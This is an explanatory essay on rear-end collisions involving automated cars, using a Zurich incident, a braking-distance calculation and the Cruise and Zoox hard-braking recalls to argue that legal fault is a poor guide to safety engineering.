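When an automated car is hit from behind, the usual defence is that the other driver was following too closely or not looking, and often that fully explains the crash. On 26 February 2026, an automated test vehicle was hit while standing in a queue in the Furttal, near Zurich. According to The Machine Record's *An automated-driving test vehicle standing in a queue in the Furttal*, the official record doesn't show whether the vehicle was in automated mode. The mode would hardly matter unless the vehicle had stopped abruptly, because any driver has to stop for a queue.

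The defence is weaker when the automated car brakes hard on an open road. For example, if two cars travel at 13 m/s (47 km/h) with a 1 s headway, the gap between them is 13 m. The driver behind takes 1.5 s to respond and then brakes at 7 m/s². If the lead car slows at 3 m/s², as people do for a traffic light, the cars come no closer than 7 m. If it brakes at 8 m/s², the driver behind hits it at about 10.6 m/s. The follower is at fault for the short headway in both cases, but the cars collide only when the lead car brakes hard.

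Two American robotaxi companies have recalled software for this kind of braking. NHTSA opened an investigation of Cruise in December 2022 after three crashes in which its cars braked hard in response to a road user approaching quickly from behind, who then hit them. The agency eventually linked ten crashes to hard braking, and Cruise recalled 1,194 vehicles in 2024. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled 258 vehicles in 2025 after its test cars braked unexpectedly and two motorcyclists ran into the back of them.

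These cases show that an automated car can contribute to a crash for which a court might blame the other driver. They don't show how common this is, since most automated cars hit from behind may have been slowing or standing for good reason. Legal fault is a reasonable way to decide who pays, but a poor guide for safety engineering, because a developer can change how its own car brakes and can't control the driver behind. To distinguish crashes that involved unneeded braking from the rest, developers could publish the car's deceleration in the few seconds before every impact from behind and what its software was braking for.
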